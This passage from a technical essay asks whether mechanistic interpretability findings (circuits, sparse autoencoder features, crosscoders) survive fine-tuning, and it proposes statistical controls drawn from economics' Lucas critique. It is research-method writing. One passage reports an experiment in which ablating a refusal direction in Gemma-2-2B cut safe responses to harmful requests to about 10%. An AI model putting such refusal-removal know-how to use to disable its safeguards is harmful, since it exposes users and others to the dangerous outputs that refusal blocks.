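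In 1983, Engle, Hendry and Richard gave this idea a statistical form, which they called super exogeneity. To test whether an equation that predicts y from x has this property, an economist finds dates when the process generating x changed, such as when a central bank adopted a new target, and checks whether the equation's coefficients stayed the same. (The full definition also requires that ignoring how x arises loses no information about the coefficients.) The regression in the earlier inflation example would fail because its intercept moved with average inflation. Passing is less conclusive. Engle, Hendry and Richard wrote that data can refute super exogeneity for past changes, but that super exogeneity for all changes "must remain a conjecture until refuted".

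Economists who applied such tests disagreed about the results. Jesper Lindé argued in 2001 that the super-exogeneity test can't detect the Lucas critique in small samples, even when the critique matters in practice. Glenn Rudebusch concluded in 2005 that the critique had only "a modest empirical importance" for models of monetary policy, and thought weak tests were unlikely to explain the failure to find shifts. Vansteenberghe adds a later finding by McLeay and Tenreyro that favours taking the critique seriously. Regressions produce a flatter Phillips curve when a central bank stabilises inflation more successfully, so the curve's flattening was itself an effect of policy.

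Lindé's warning applies to any small test, even if Rudebusch is right about monetary policy. Suppose the effect of an attention head varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 1, and fine-tuning reduces its average by 0.3. A standard test at the 5% level would detect the drop less than a fifth of the time with 25 independent prompts for each checkpoint, and about 99% of the time with 400. Finding no significant change in a small test is therefore weak evidence of invariance. It is better to report a confidence interval for the change and claim invariance only if the whole interval lies between −δ and δ. In this example, the 95% interval extends about 0.55 on either side of the estimate with 25 prompts per checkpoint, and about 0.14 with 400.

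Training runs often take far more compute than prompts, so researchers can test an explanation on fewer of them. If an explanation holds in three runs drawn at random from U, it could still fail in up to 63% of such runs, at the 95% confidence level. Ten successes lower that bound to 26%, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%. No sample can show that an explanation holds under every change in U, but researchers can estimate the share of changes under which it holds, which is close to Haavelmo's degree of autonomy.

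These considerations suggest four tests:

1. Run a transfer test and measure the explanation's error.
2. Repeat the original ablation, patching or steering experiments on the new checkpoint and compare the sizes of the effects.
3. Score a random explanation of the same size, and one refitted to the new checkpoint, on the same task.
4. Record the predictions before the training run begins.

The second test is needed because a circuit may still reproduce the model's answers after the model has started to reach them differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the outputs agree, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate activations also match at each step. Repeating the interventions checks whether the named components still have the effects described in the explanation, though it doesn't compare every step.

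The third test places the old probe's transfer score on a scale between the scores of a random probe and a refitted one. If the random probe has an AUROC of 0.50, the old probe 0.80 and the refitted probe 0.95, the old probe achieves two thirds of the refitted probe's improvement over chance. Comparing against a random baseline also identifies explanations that are stable only because they never described the network. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, gives an example from image models. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a model's decision, but one study found that they barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values.

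Recording predictions in advance prevents a researcher from later rescuing a failed explanation by choosing a new rule or a narrower U. The record should specify the components, the expected effects, the error bound and the kinds of training covered. A prediction that "the circuit will be mostly preserved" is too vague unless it includes a number.

### Which level should be more invariant

Researchers also disagree about what kind of explanation to look for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic if it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, refers to things that really exist in the network, traces a causal chain from input to output without gaps, and is falsifiable. None of these criteria requires the explanation to stay valid after further training. Their definition of explanatory faithfulness refers to one model and one data distribution, so an explanation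 that was accurate only until the next round of training would qualify.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should start from coarser regularities. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann advised scientists to work "at the level of most invariances". Models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which Hendrycks and Hiscott take as evidence that the organisation of the components matters more than the components themselves. They favour representation engineering, which studies and manipulates patterns of activity across many neurons.

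Williams and colleagues reject the charge that mechanistic research is reductionist. Biologists find mechanisms in cells, organs and whole organisms, and none of these levels is more mechanistic than the others. On this view, a pattern spread across thousands of neurons can also be part of a mechanism, and much of the disagreement is about where to start. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that low-level explanations may be difficult or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones.

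The evidence on stability doesn't clearly favour coarse explanations. The name-copying algorithm in Pythia-160m outlasted some of the heads that carried it out, which supports Hendrycks and Hiscott. But in Haavelmo's example, the coarse relation between pedal and speed was fragile. A coarse regularity lasts if the details beneath it can change without affecting it, just as the pressure of a gas doesn't depend on which molecules strike the wall. Behavioural regularities often lack this protection because post-training is meant to change behaviour. A model that keeps its behaviour after losing a layer may still change quickly when developers reward different answers.

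Hendrycks and Hiscott also object that a short explanation of a huge model leaves out the edge cases, where risks often arise. They make this objection to mechanistic explanations, but it applies at least as strongly to coarse ones. "The model refuses dangerous requests" is short and often true, but it leaves out the exceptions a safety team needs to know about.

The best level therefore depends on U. For a frozen model, the lowest-level description stays exact on new inputs but is too detailed to be very useful. If developers change the tools or software around a frozen model, even a perfect explanation of the network may not predict what the whole system does. If the weights change, the most promising level seems to be an intermediate one that describes the steps of an algorithm without specifying which heads carry them out. This hypothesis still needs testing, and a similar case in economics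 is a reason for caution. Economists favoured forward-looking models partly because they expected these to survive policy changes, but Estrella and Fuhrer found in 2003 that some were less stable than better-fitting backward-looking models.

Researchers can test two levels at once with causal abstraction, which Williams and colleagues discuss as a way to connect high-level and low-level descriptions. They write down an algorithm and map each of its variables to some part of the network. If the explanation is right, changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding activations in the network should have matching effects. After further training, researchers can first test the old algorithm with the old map. If that fails, they can keep the algorithm and refit only the map, using separate prompts for fitting and testing. If the algorithm then works, and a random algorithm with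 a map refitted in the same way does not, the mechanism has probably moved to different components.

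## Whether circuits survive fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues' study of the box task established the early view that fine-tuning improves existing mechanisms instead of replacing them. They drew this conclusion because the 72-head circuit from Llama-7B kept a faithfulness of 0.88 to 0.97 in three fine-tuned models. Jain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, using small models and synthetic tasks. Later studies have found larger changes, and some have questioned how meaningful a circuit's survival is.

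### How the box circuit works

Prakash and colleagues found the circuit by path patching, which measures the effect of a single connection between two components. They paired each of 300 prompts with a second prompt that had different objects, box labels and query. They then replaced the signal along one connection with the signal from the second prompt, and calculated

score = (p_patched − p_original) / p_original,

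where p is the probability of the correct object. If patching a connection lowers this probability from 0.60 to 0.45, the score is −0.25. They looked first for heads that directly affect the final logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back through the model. This gave 90 heads. They dropped the ones that added less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72, and kept every MLP block in place throughout.

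The heads form four groups, which act in this order:

1. Five heads collect information at the point where the sentence says what is in the queried box.
2. Twenty heads at the box's label in the question detect the position of the right object.
3. Seven heads pass this position on to the last token.
4. Forty heads at the last token use the position to find the object and copy its name.

The claim about position can be tested because it predicts a specific wrong answer. Suppose one prompt lists a document, a pot and a cross, and asks about the box with the document. Another lists a book, a cup and a computer, and asks about the box with the computer. Copying the output of a group of heads from the second run into the first should make the model answer "cross", the third object in the first prompt, if those heads carry the position, or "computer" if they carry the object itself.

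Prakash and colleagues used component masking to find out what information each head carries. This method gives every head a switch that determines whether to patch it, and trains the switches to make the predicted answer as likely as possible while patching few heads. All forty heads in the last group carried the object, and most of the heads that detect or pass on the position carried the position. The role of the first five heads remained unclear. The same subsets of heads had the same functions in all three fine-tuned models.

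This is better evidence of survival than the faithfulness scores. A circuit could keep giving right answers by a new method, but that method would be unlikely to give the same predicted wrong answers. The account of position is incomplete, however. When the second prompt contained some extra text or different punctuation, patching the heads that pass on the position gave the predicted answer 34 to 38% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. When one sentence in the second prompt named the box before the object, the figure fell to 16%. The researchers could therefore give only a rough description of the algorithm that survived fine-tuning.

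### How much of the improvement the old circuit explains

Fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic, which produced Goat-7B, raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%. To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues patched activations across models. They ran both models on the same prompt and replaced the outputs of some of Llama's heads with those of the same heads in Goat. Replacing the outputs of the heads that copy the object's name was enough to raise Llama-7B to Goat-7B's accuracy. Replacing the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially.

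This result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the name-copying heads themselves. These heads come last, so their outputs in Goat-7B already reflect any improvement in the earlier steps. Swapping the heads' weights instead of their outputs would isolate their own contribution.

The faithfulness scores are also less impressive given how much accuracy improved. The full Goat-7B model is 16 percentage points more accurate than Llama-7B, but the old circuit's own accuracy rose by only 7 points, or 44% of the gain. In FLoat-7B, which was fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data but with all the weights free to change, it rose by 6 points, or 38% of the gain. These shares are rough, because each accuracy comes from 500 prompts and has a standard error of about 2 points. Even if the old circuit had not improved at all, its faithfulness in Goat-7B would have been 0.66 / 0.82 = 0.80.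 Its actual score of 0.89 is a little less than halfway from there to 1, the score it would have had if it had improved as much as the full model. The score of 0.97 came from Vicuna-7B, which was only one point more accurate on the task than Llama-7B, so there was almost no change to explain.

Prakash and colleagues took the larger, 175-head circuits in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B as a sign that fine-tuning had added components. But they started from 200 candidate heads in these models and only 90 in Llama-7B, so their settings may explain part of the difference. In each new circuit, 54 of the 72 original heads appear in the same group as before. The overlap, measured as shared heads divided by all heads in either circuit, is 54 / 193 = 0.28. The maximum for circuits of these sizes is 72 / 175 = 0.41, so the low overlap alone does not show that the mechanism is largely new.

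Many of the extra heads may already have worked on the task before fine-tuning. When Prakash and colleagues ran Goat-7B's circuit alone in Llama-7B, it answered 77% of questions correctly, compared with 66% for the whole of Llama-7B. They suspect that the ablation removed heads that work against the right answer. FLoat-7B's circuit showed a much smaller effect, at 69%. When the team removed the seven heads that pass on the position, Llama-7B still answered 23% of questions correctly, but the 72-head circuit answered only 2%, so the original search had probably missed some useful heads. Fine-tuning could have strengthened these heads, or weakened the ones that interfered, without adding any new ones.

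### Tasks the model could not do before

The box task may favour circuit survival, because Llama-7B was already fairly good at it and the developers fine-tuned on other things. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Xu Wang, Yan Hu and colleagues set a harder test of survival by fine-tuning Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problem that it did badly. Full fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 18% to 79% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 16% to 92% on continuing number sequences.

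They searched for a new circuit at every checkpoint with a method called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). It treats the model as a graph in which the nodes are heads and MLP blocks and the edges are the connections between them. Patching every edge separately would take too long, so the method estimates all the effects together:

score of an edge = |(corrupted activation − clean activation) · average gradient|.

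The gradient measures how quickly the loss changes with the activation, and the method averages it over several points between the clean and corrupted prompts. Wang and colleagues kept the 5% of edges with the highest scores. The resulting circuits usually had faithfulness above 80%, even before fine-tuning, when most of the answers they reproduced were wrong.

To measure how fast the circuits changed, they used

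change rate = (1/n) × Σ (number of changes between consecutive checkpoints / size of the first circuit),

where n is the number of intervals between checkpoints. If a circuit starts with 1,000 edges and 300, 200 and 100 of them change in three successive intervals, the rate is 20%. Edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes in the three tasks they highlight. Most of the added and deleted edges were in the middle layers, and the earliest layers changed very little. The pattern held for full fine-tuning as well as for several methods that train only a few extra weights, and it held in two larger models, where circuits changed faster.

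This seems to contradict the finding that fine-tuning mostly preserves a circuit and adds to it, but some of the difference between nodes and edges comes from how they are counted. A node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. Suppose each node has five edges, and each edge has an independent 30% chance of dropping out. The chance that a node loses all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so the list of nodes would barely change even though about 30% of the edges dropped out. The change rate also counts an edge twice if it drops out and later returns, which small changes in score could cause for an edge near the 5% cutoff.

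Still, the edge changes probably contain some information about where the model needed to change. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while the original weights stay frozen. Wang and colleagues gave larger matrices to the five layers whose edges had changed most, and reached 82.7% on addition and subtraction up to 300, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random.

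The two studies also ran different tests. Wang and colleagues compared circuits that they had found separately in the old and new models. They did not apply the old circuit to the new model, so their results don't show how much of the task the old circuit still performed. Prakash and colleagues did apply it, but they defined their circuit as a list of heads, which can stay the same while the connections between the heads change. Both conclusions could be right. Training on other material may leave a circuit that already works mostly in place, while training on a task the model can't do, or directly on a behaviour such as refusal, may change the circuit more.

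### Base and instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning is the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) compares circuits in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It studies anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. Each prompt contained a sentence about a slot machine with a low or high number in it, followed by a factual question with nine numerical options. In the control prompts, a string of X's replaced the number.

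They measured the effect with m, the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option that matches the anchor. To test a circuit, they ran the control prompt but replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from the anchored prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the difference in m between the control and anchored runs that remains after this replacement, and it exceeds 1 if the difference grows.

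Instruction tuning changed the circuits little, as measured by edge overlap. When each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges, the circuits of the base and tuned versions shared 64 to 66% of their edges. Within one model, the circuits for low and high anchors shared 66 to 71%, so tuning the model changed the circuit only slightly more than changing the number in the prompt did.

Circuits also seemed to transfer well on average. Owusu and colleagues averaged faithfulness over circuits of every size, from none of the edges to all of them, and circuits found in one version of a model scored between 0.90 and 0.99 in the other. Random sets of edges scored about 0.25 to 0.33. But circuits with more than a tenth of the edges make up 90% of this average, and an understandable explanation requires much smaller ones. The table gives the scores in the two instruction-tuned models for circuits with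 5% of the edges. Random circuits of this size scored 0.

| Model and anchor | The model's own circuit | The base model's circuit | The model's own circuit for the other anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, low | 0.89 | 1.86 | 1.74 |
| Qwen, high | 1.07 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Llama, low | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Llama, high | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

In the tuned model, the base model's circuit recovered 17% of the effect in one case and overshot it by 86% in another. Transfer from tuned to base was also uneven. On low anchors, a circuit from the tuned version of Qwen scored 0.29 in the base model, compared with 0.92 for the base model's own circuit. Owusu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes which edges matter most, and that interventions may need re-checking after post-training.

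The same scores also suggest that small circuits became less reliable in the tuned models, even without any transfer between models. When a base model's circuit for one anchor was used for the other, its score differed by only 0.03 on average from that of the model's own circuit for that anchor. In the tuned models, the average difference was 0.52, no better than the 0.42 for circuits transferred from the base model. Tuned Llama's own circuit for low anchors recovered only 41% of the effect. This evidence is only suggestive, since there were four comparisons of each kind. Still, a failed transfer from a base model is hard to interpret without a transfer within the tuned model for comparison.

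### Circuits that serve many tasks

All three studies assume that a circuit for a task explains how the model does that task in particular. Li and Subramani tested this assumption in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they found a circuit made up of the top 10% of components. They then defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

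Circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent. With EAP-IG, a median of 89% of an example's circuit also belonged to the task's circuit. But these circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani ablated each task's own circuit, then the circuits of the other five tasks, and found that ablating its own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more. With circuits of individual MLP neurons, this gap was 29.4 points, but the median share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit fell to 4%. SAE features, which they tried in one model, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

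The main objection to the evidence for survival is that a circuit made of general-purpose components would survive almost any successful fine-tuning, so its survival would tell us little about the task. Nearly any behaviour depends on some of these components, and fine-tuning that destroyed them would ruin the model. Neuron circuits avoid this problem, but they vary so much between examples that a difference between two checkpoints could easily come from the choice of examples.

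Comparing circuits by overlap makes the problem worse, because in these experiments circuits for two different tasks overlapped more (0.56) than circuits that two methods found for the same task (0.23). Wang and colleagues also found that the addition and subtraction task shared 51 of its 100 highest-scoring edges with the multiplication and division task. These figures make an overlap of two thirds between a base model and its tuned version less striking, though the models and methods differ.

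The objection applies less strongly to the box circuit, which includes only attention heads, because the components that tasks share are mostly MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks account for 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks. But tasks can also share heads. Li and Subramani cite work by Merullo and colleagues, who found that the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. The random circuits in the box study got almost nothing right, so 72 arbitrary heads aren't enough, but 72 heads from another task's circuit might be.

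Li and Subramani suggest that models may learn operations that support many behaviours, which could help them generalise, so reuse isn't necessarily a flaw in the explanation. But the same head can carry an object's position in one task and something else in another, so the researcher has to describe what it carries in the task being studied and check that description after fine-tuning.

Li and Subramani also followed one model, OLMo-2-1B, through pretraining and measured how much its circuits mattered at ten checkpoints. Their measure compares ablating the circuit with ablating a random set of components of the same size and type:

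necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model.

If the full model gets everything right and the two ablations reduce its accuracy to 80% and 20%, the necessity is 60%. On the task of completing the sentence about John and Mary, necessity was between 50 and 70% for nearly all of the main training run, then fell to between 9 and 13% after a final stage on curated data. That stage used about 51 billion tokens, little more than 1% of the 4 trillion in the main run.

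Each checkpoint had its own circuit, so the drop does not show that a circuit failed to transfer. Components outside the circuit may have taken over part of the task, or removing a random set may have become more damaging. The model has only 272 components, and Li and Subramani warn that removing even a few at random can greatly reduce its accuracy. The result also covers only one task in one small model, and the final stage was late pretraining, not fine-tuning. Still, a researcher who measured the circuit's importance shortly before that stage would have greatly overestimated its importance afterwards.

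### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

A behaviour may also not have a single correct circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, each with about 536 valid interpretations on average. When they instead started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, more than one algorithm passed the causal tests perfectly, and the same algorithm could fit several places in the network.

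Larger networks seem to have the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the input statistics of a task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and reported circuits that differ in structure but can replace one another. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. The first result would make many differences between circuits harmless, while the second would mean that researchers can reach conflicting conclusions about the same checkpoint even before fine-tuning.

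Suppose a model has two circuits, A and B, that can each do a task. A search finds A before fine-tuning and B afterwards. Training may have moved the task from A to B, or it may have changed nothing important and only switched which of two closely ranked circuits came first, as rewording the prompts can do. Refitting can't distinguish these possibilities. A better test is to run B in the old checkpoint. If B already worked there, finding it after fine-tuning doesn't show that fine-tuning created it. The 77% that Goat-7B's circuit scored in Llama-7B comes from this kind of test.

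Circuits can also pass the usual tests without containing anything specific to the question. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons that affected Qwen3-0.6B's answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The reduction also occurred on rephrased and new questions. But when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. Their activations were almost constant, so zeroing them had removed a steady signal that the model relied on for all these questions. There was no sign that this signal contained information about any particular city. Such neurons could easily survive fine-tuning, and a researcher might then wrongly report that the mechanism for recalling capitals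 had survived.

In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that take two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the first-step question often made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. If fine-tuning disabled one of these subsets, a transfer test of that subset would fail even though the other might still work.

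### Controls for a claim of survival

Random circuits and refitted circuits are not enough to support a claim that a circuit survived fine-tuning. The results so far suggest five further controls:

1. **A circuit from another task.** The researcher takes a circuit of the same size for an unrelated task and applies it to the new checkpoint. If the old circuit scores 0.89 and the unrelated one 0.80, most of the score reflects shared machinery.
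2. **Transfer in both directions.** Running the new circuit in the old checkpoint shows whether it was already available before fine-tuning.
3. **Patches with a predicted answer.** The researcher copies activations from another prompt and predicts which wrong answer will follow, before and after fine-tuning. This excludes constant signals of the kind Yavuz found.
4. **A baseline for improvement.** If accuracy has changed, the researcher reports how much of the change the old circuit reproduces, as well as its faithfulness.
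5. **The same search settings.** The number of candidates, the cutoff and the final size should be the same for both checkpoints, and the scores should be for circuits small enough to explain something.

None of the three fine-tuning studies had all five. Prakash and colleagues tested transfer in both directions and used patches with predicted answers, but they changed the number of candidate heads between models and did not compare against a circuit from another task. Owusu and colleagues transferred equal-sized circuits in both directions, and their comparison of low and high anchors provides a baseline within each model, though the two anchors are versions of one task. Wang and colleagues kept the cutoff fixed and checked how circuits changed when they altered the problems, but did not test transfer.

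The control with another task's circuit is probably the most urgent, because it could change how researchers interpret existing results. It would also take little work. For the box circuit, researchers would need to find 72 heads for another task in Llama-7B and run them on the same 500 box prompts in Goat-7B. If accuracy were near zero, as it was with the random heads, there would be much stronger evidence that a mechanism specific to the box task survived fine-tuning.

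## Whether features survive further training

A researcher can find an old circuit's attention heads in a fine-tuned checkpoint by their layer and index, but features have no fixed location. Researchers extract most features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fitted to one checkpoint's activations, so an apparent change in a feature may come from the model or from the SAE.

### How a sparse autoencoder defines a feature

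An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which adds up the directions of the active features to approximate the original activation. For an activation x, a common type called a TopK SAE computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where the W's and b's are learned weights. The vector z has one entry per feature, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Other SAEs allow any number of active features but add a penalty on their total activity:

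loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ.

A feature has two parts, a direction in the model's activations and a rule for when the feature is active. After fine-tuning, the direction may still be useful for describing the activations, but the feature may become active on different text.

Researchers compare the features of two checkpoints in three ways:

1. **Reuse.** They apply the old SAE unchanged to the new checkpoint, which is a transfer test.
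2. **Matching.** They train a second SAE on the new checkpoint and pair its features with the old ones, which is a refit test.
3. **Sharing.** They train one dictionary on both checkpoints at once.

Matching is the hardest method to interpret. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) rejects it for tracking concepts through pretraining, because researchers can't directly compare the feature spaces of separately trained SAEs. One matching rule pairs each direction with the most similar one in the other SAE and counts the feature as shared if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.7. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied this rule to vision-model SAEs that differed only in their random seed. About 29% of the features matched, and the median similarity to the best match was 0.40. The same figures from SAEs trained before and after fine-tuning would therefore not be evidence that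 the model had changed.

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduce this problem in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* by training the old SAE further on the fine-tuned model, so that each new feature can be traced to the old feature it started from.

### Old dictionaries on new models

An early test of reuse was encouraging. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained an SAE on a middle layer of Mistral-7B and applied it to the chat model that developers had made from it. They replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and calculated

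loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L),

where L is the model's normal next-token loss, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstructions, and L₀ is the loss with all the activations set to zero. The base model's SAE recovered 98.85%, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model itself.

These percentages make the two SAEs look more alike than they are. The baseline loss, L₀, was 10.37, about the loss from guessing uniformly among Mistral's 32,000 tokens, so even a poor reconstruction would score well. Kissane and colleagues call this baseline very unrealistic. The base SAE raised the loss by 0.10 and the chat SAE by 0.08. The base SAE also explained less of the variance in the activations (60.9% vs. 69.2%) while using more features per token (126 vs. 101).

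They had excluded unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. With these included, the explained variance fell to 32.2%. Training the base SAE on 5 million more tokens raised it to 65.4%, close to the 69.4% of the chat SAE, which was trained on 800 million tokens. But they didn't check whether the adapted features were still as interpretable.

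Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) failed to transfer between the base and chat versions of Gemma v1 2B, whose weights are unusually different. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also found that SAEs transferred poorly for a 2B Gemma model, but much better for Mistral-7B. Its comparison of individual features suggested that some might transfer in Gemma even though the SAE as a whole did not.

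Chat models differ from base models in both their weights and the text they usually process. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained SAEs on the base models with web text. Switching to chat text raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5 percentage points, and switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3, so most of the loss came from the change in text. The Qwen models showed almost no loss, perhaps because their developers included many conversations in pretraining.

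Galichin and colleagues then ran both models of each pair on the same web text and selected the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13 to 17% of tokens. On these tokens, the old SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation had 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared error of using the base activation as a guess. The SAE could therefore describe at least part of what had changed, but it used a different set of features to do so. The overlap between the two models' active features, defined as for circuits, was between 0.1 and 0.5, which means that the models shared about 18 to 67 of the 100 features active in each model per token.

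They call this feature drift, and argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. These measurements alone are weak evidence for that claim, because a dictionary of 65,536 directions might reconstruct a new activation well even if the individual directions no longer had their old meanings.

An experiment on refusal is more informative because it includes a causal test. Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 SAE features in Gemma-2-2B whose activity rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only 5 features appeared in both lists. The researchers then combined the features in each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, and removed each approximation from the chat model's activations. Removing the one built from the chat model's list reduced the share of safe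 responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as did removing the true refusal direction. Removing the one built from the base model's list reduced it only to about 70%.

The old dictionary thus contained directions that could control refusal, but anyone who had used the base model's activity to choose them before fine-tuning would have chosen mostly the wrong ones. Part of the difference between the two models may come from the prompts, since only the chat model received them in chat format. A feature's label can also go out of date even if its direction stays the same, because the label describes the text that used to activate the feature.

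### Similar activations with different features

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that two measures of how much fine-tuning changes a model gave very different results. He fine-tuned separate copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. He then compared each copy with the original on the same text, using the cosine similarity of their raw activations and the similarity of their SAE feature activities. The table gives the results for one late layer.

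| Fine-tuning task | Training examples | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Both columns can be right, for three reasons. First, a cosine similarity of 0.96 allows more change than it might seem. It corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees between the two activations, and if they are equally long, the difference between them is 28% as long as either one.

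Second, cosine similarity can miss changes in small components when both activations share a large one. Suppose an activation is (10, 1, 0) before fine-tuning and (10, 0, 1) afterwards, where the second and third entries represent two concepts. The cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. But an SAE subtracts its decoder bias, b_dec, before it computes the features. If b_dec is (10, 0, 0), the remainders are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0.

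Third, the SAEs in this study set a feature's activity to zero when it is below that feature's threshold. If the threshold is 1, a fall from 1.05 to 0.95 switches the feature off.

A dominant direction can also inflate reconstruction scores. In the vision model from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, one direction accounted for 96% of the variance. The SAE left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34% of the variance outside that direction. An SAE trained before fine-tuning could therefore get an excellent overall score on the fine-tuned model while losing much of the information about particular concepts.

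To find out which features fine-tuning disrupts, Chopra calculated the main directions in which it had moved the activations. He shifted the original model's activations by one standard deviation along each direction and counted the features that switched on or off. This test finds the features that are sensitive to typical changes, but they may not be the ones that switched in the fine-tuned model. Some may have been so close to their thresholds that almost any small shift would have switched them. Shifting the activations by the same distance in random directions would show how many switches are specific to fine-tuning.

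### One dictionary for both models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training a single dictionary on both models, which removes the need to match features afterwards. A crosscoder takes the activations of the base and chat models on the same text, h_base and h_chat, and computes one activity level f for each feature:

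f = ReLU(e_base · h_base + e_chat · h_chat + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and the e's are encoder weights. Each feature has two directions, d_base and d_chat. Leaving out constant terms, the reconstructions are

ĥ_base = Σ f d_base and ĥ_chat = Σ f d_chat,

summed over all features, and training minimises

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖).

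If a feature is useful only for the chat model, training the crosscoder shrinks d_base towards zero, so researchers compare the lengths of d_base and d_chat. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a feature "chat-only" if d_base is at most a fifth as long as d_chat, and "shared" if the lengths differ by no more than about a fifth. Earlier researchers had suspected that chat-only features were concepts that fine-tuning introduced. Minder and colleagues showed two ways the sparsity penalty can make a shared concept look chat-only.

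The first is shrinkage, which can make a weak concept appear to be absent. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and the feature's activity is 1. For a true strength c and a direction of length d, the relevant part of the loss is (c − d)² + λd. This is smallest at d = c − λ/2, or at zero if c is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the direction has length 0.8 in the chat model and 0 in the base model.

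The second is decoupling, in which training learns separate features for a concept that both models share. Suppose the concept has a direction of length 1 in both models and an activity of 1. One shared feature incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. Two features, one for each model, incur λ + λ = 2λ and reconstruct the activations equally well. Because the loss is the same, training can end with two features, and the chat model's copy then looks new.

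Decoupling is especially likely when fine-tuning changes which text a concept is active on. If the concept is active in both models on some text, only in the base model on other text, and only in the chat model on the rest, an accurate description needs three features. The crosscoder can reach the same loss with two, one for each model. Galichin and colleagues call this change in activation feature drift, so the original crosscoder can show a new feature where they would identify an old one that is active on new text.

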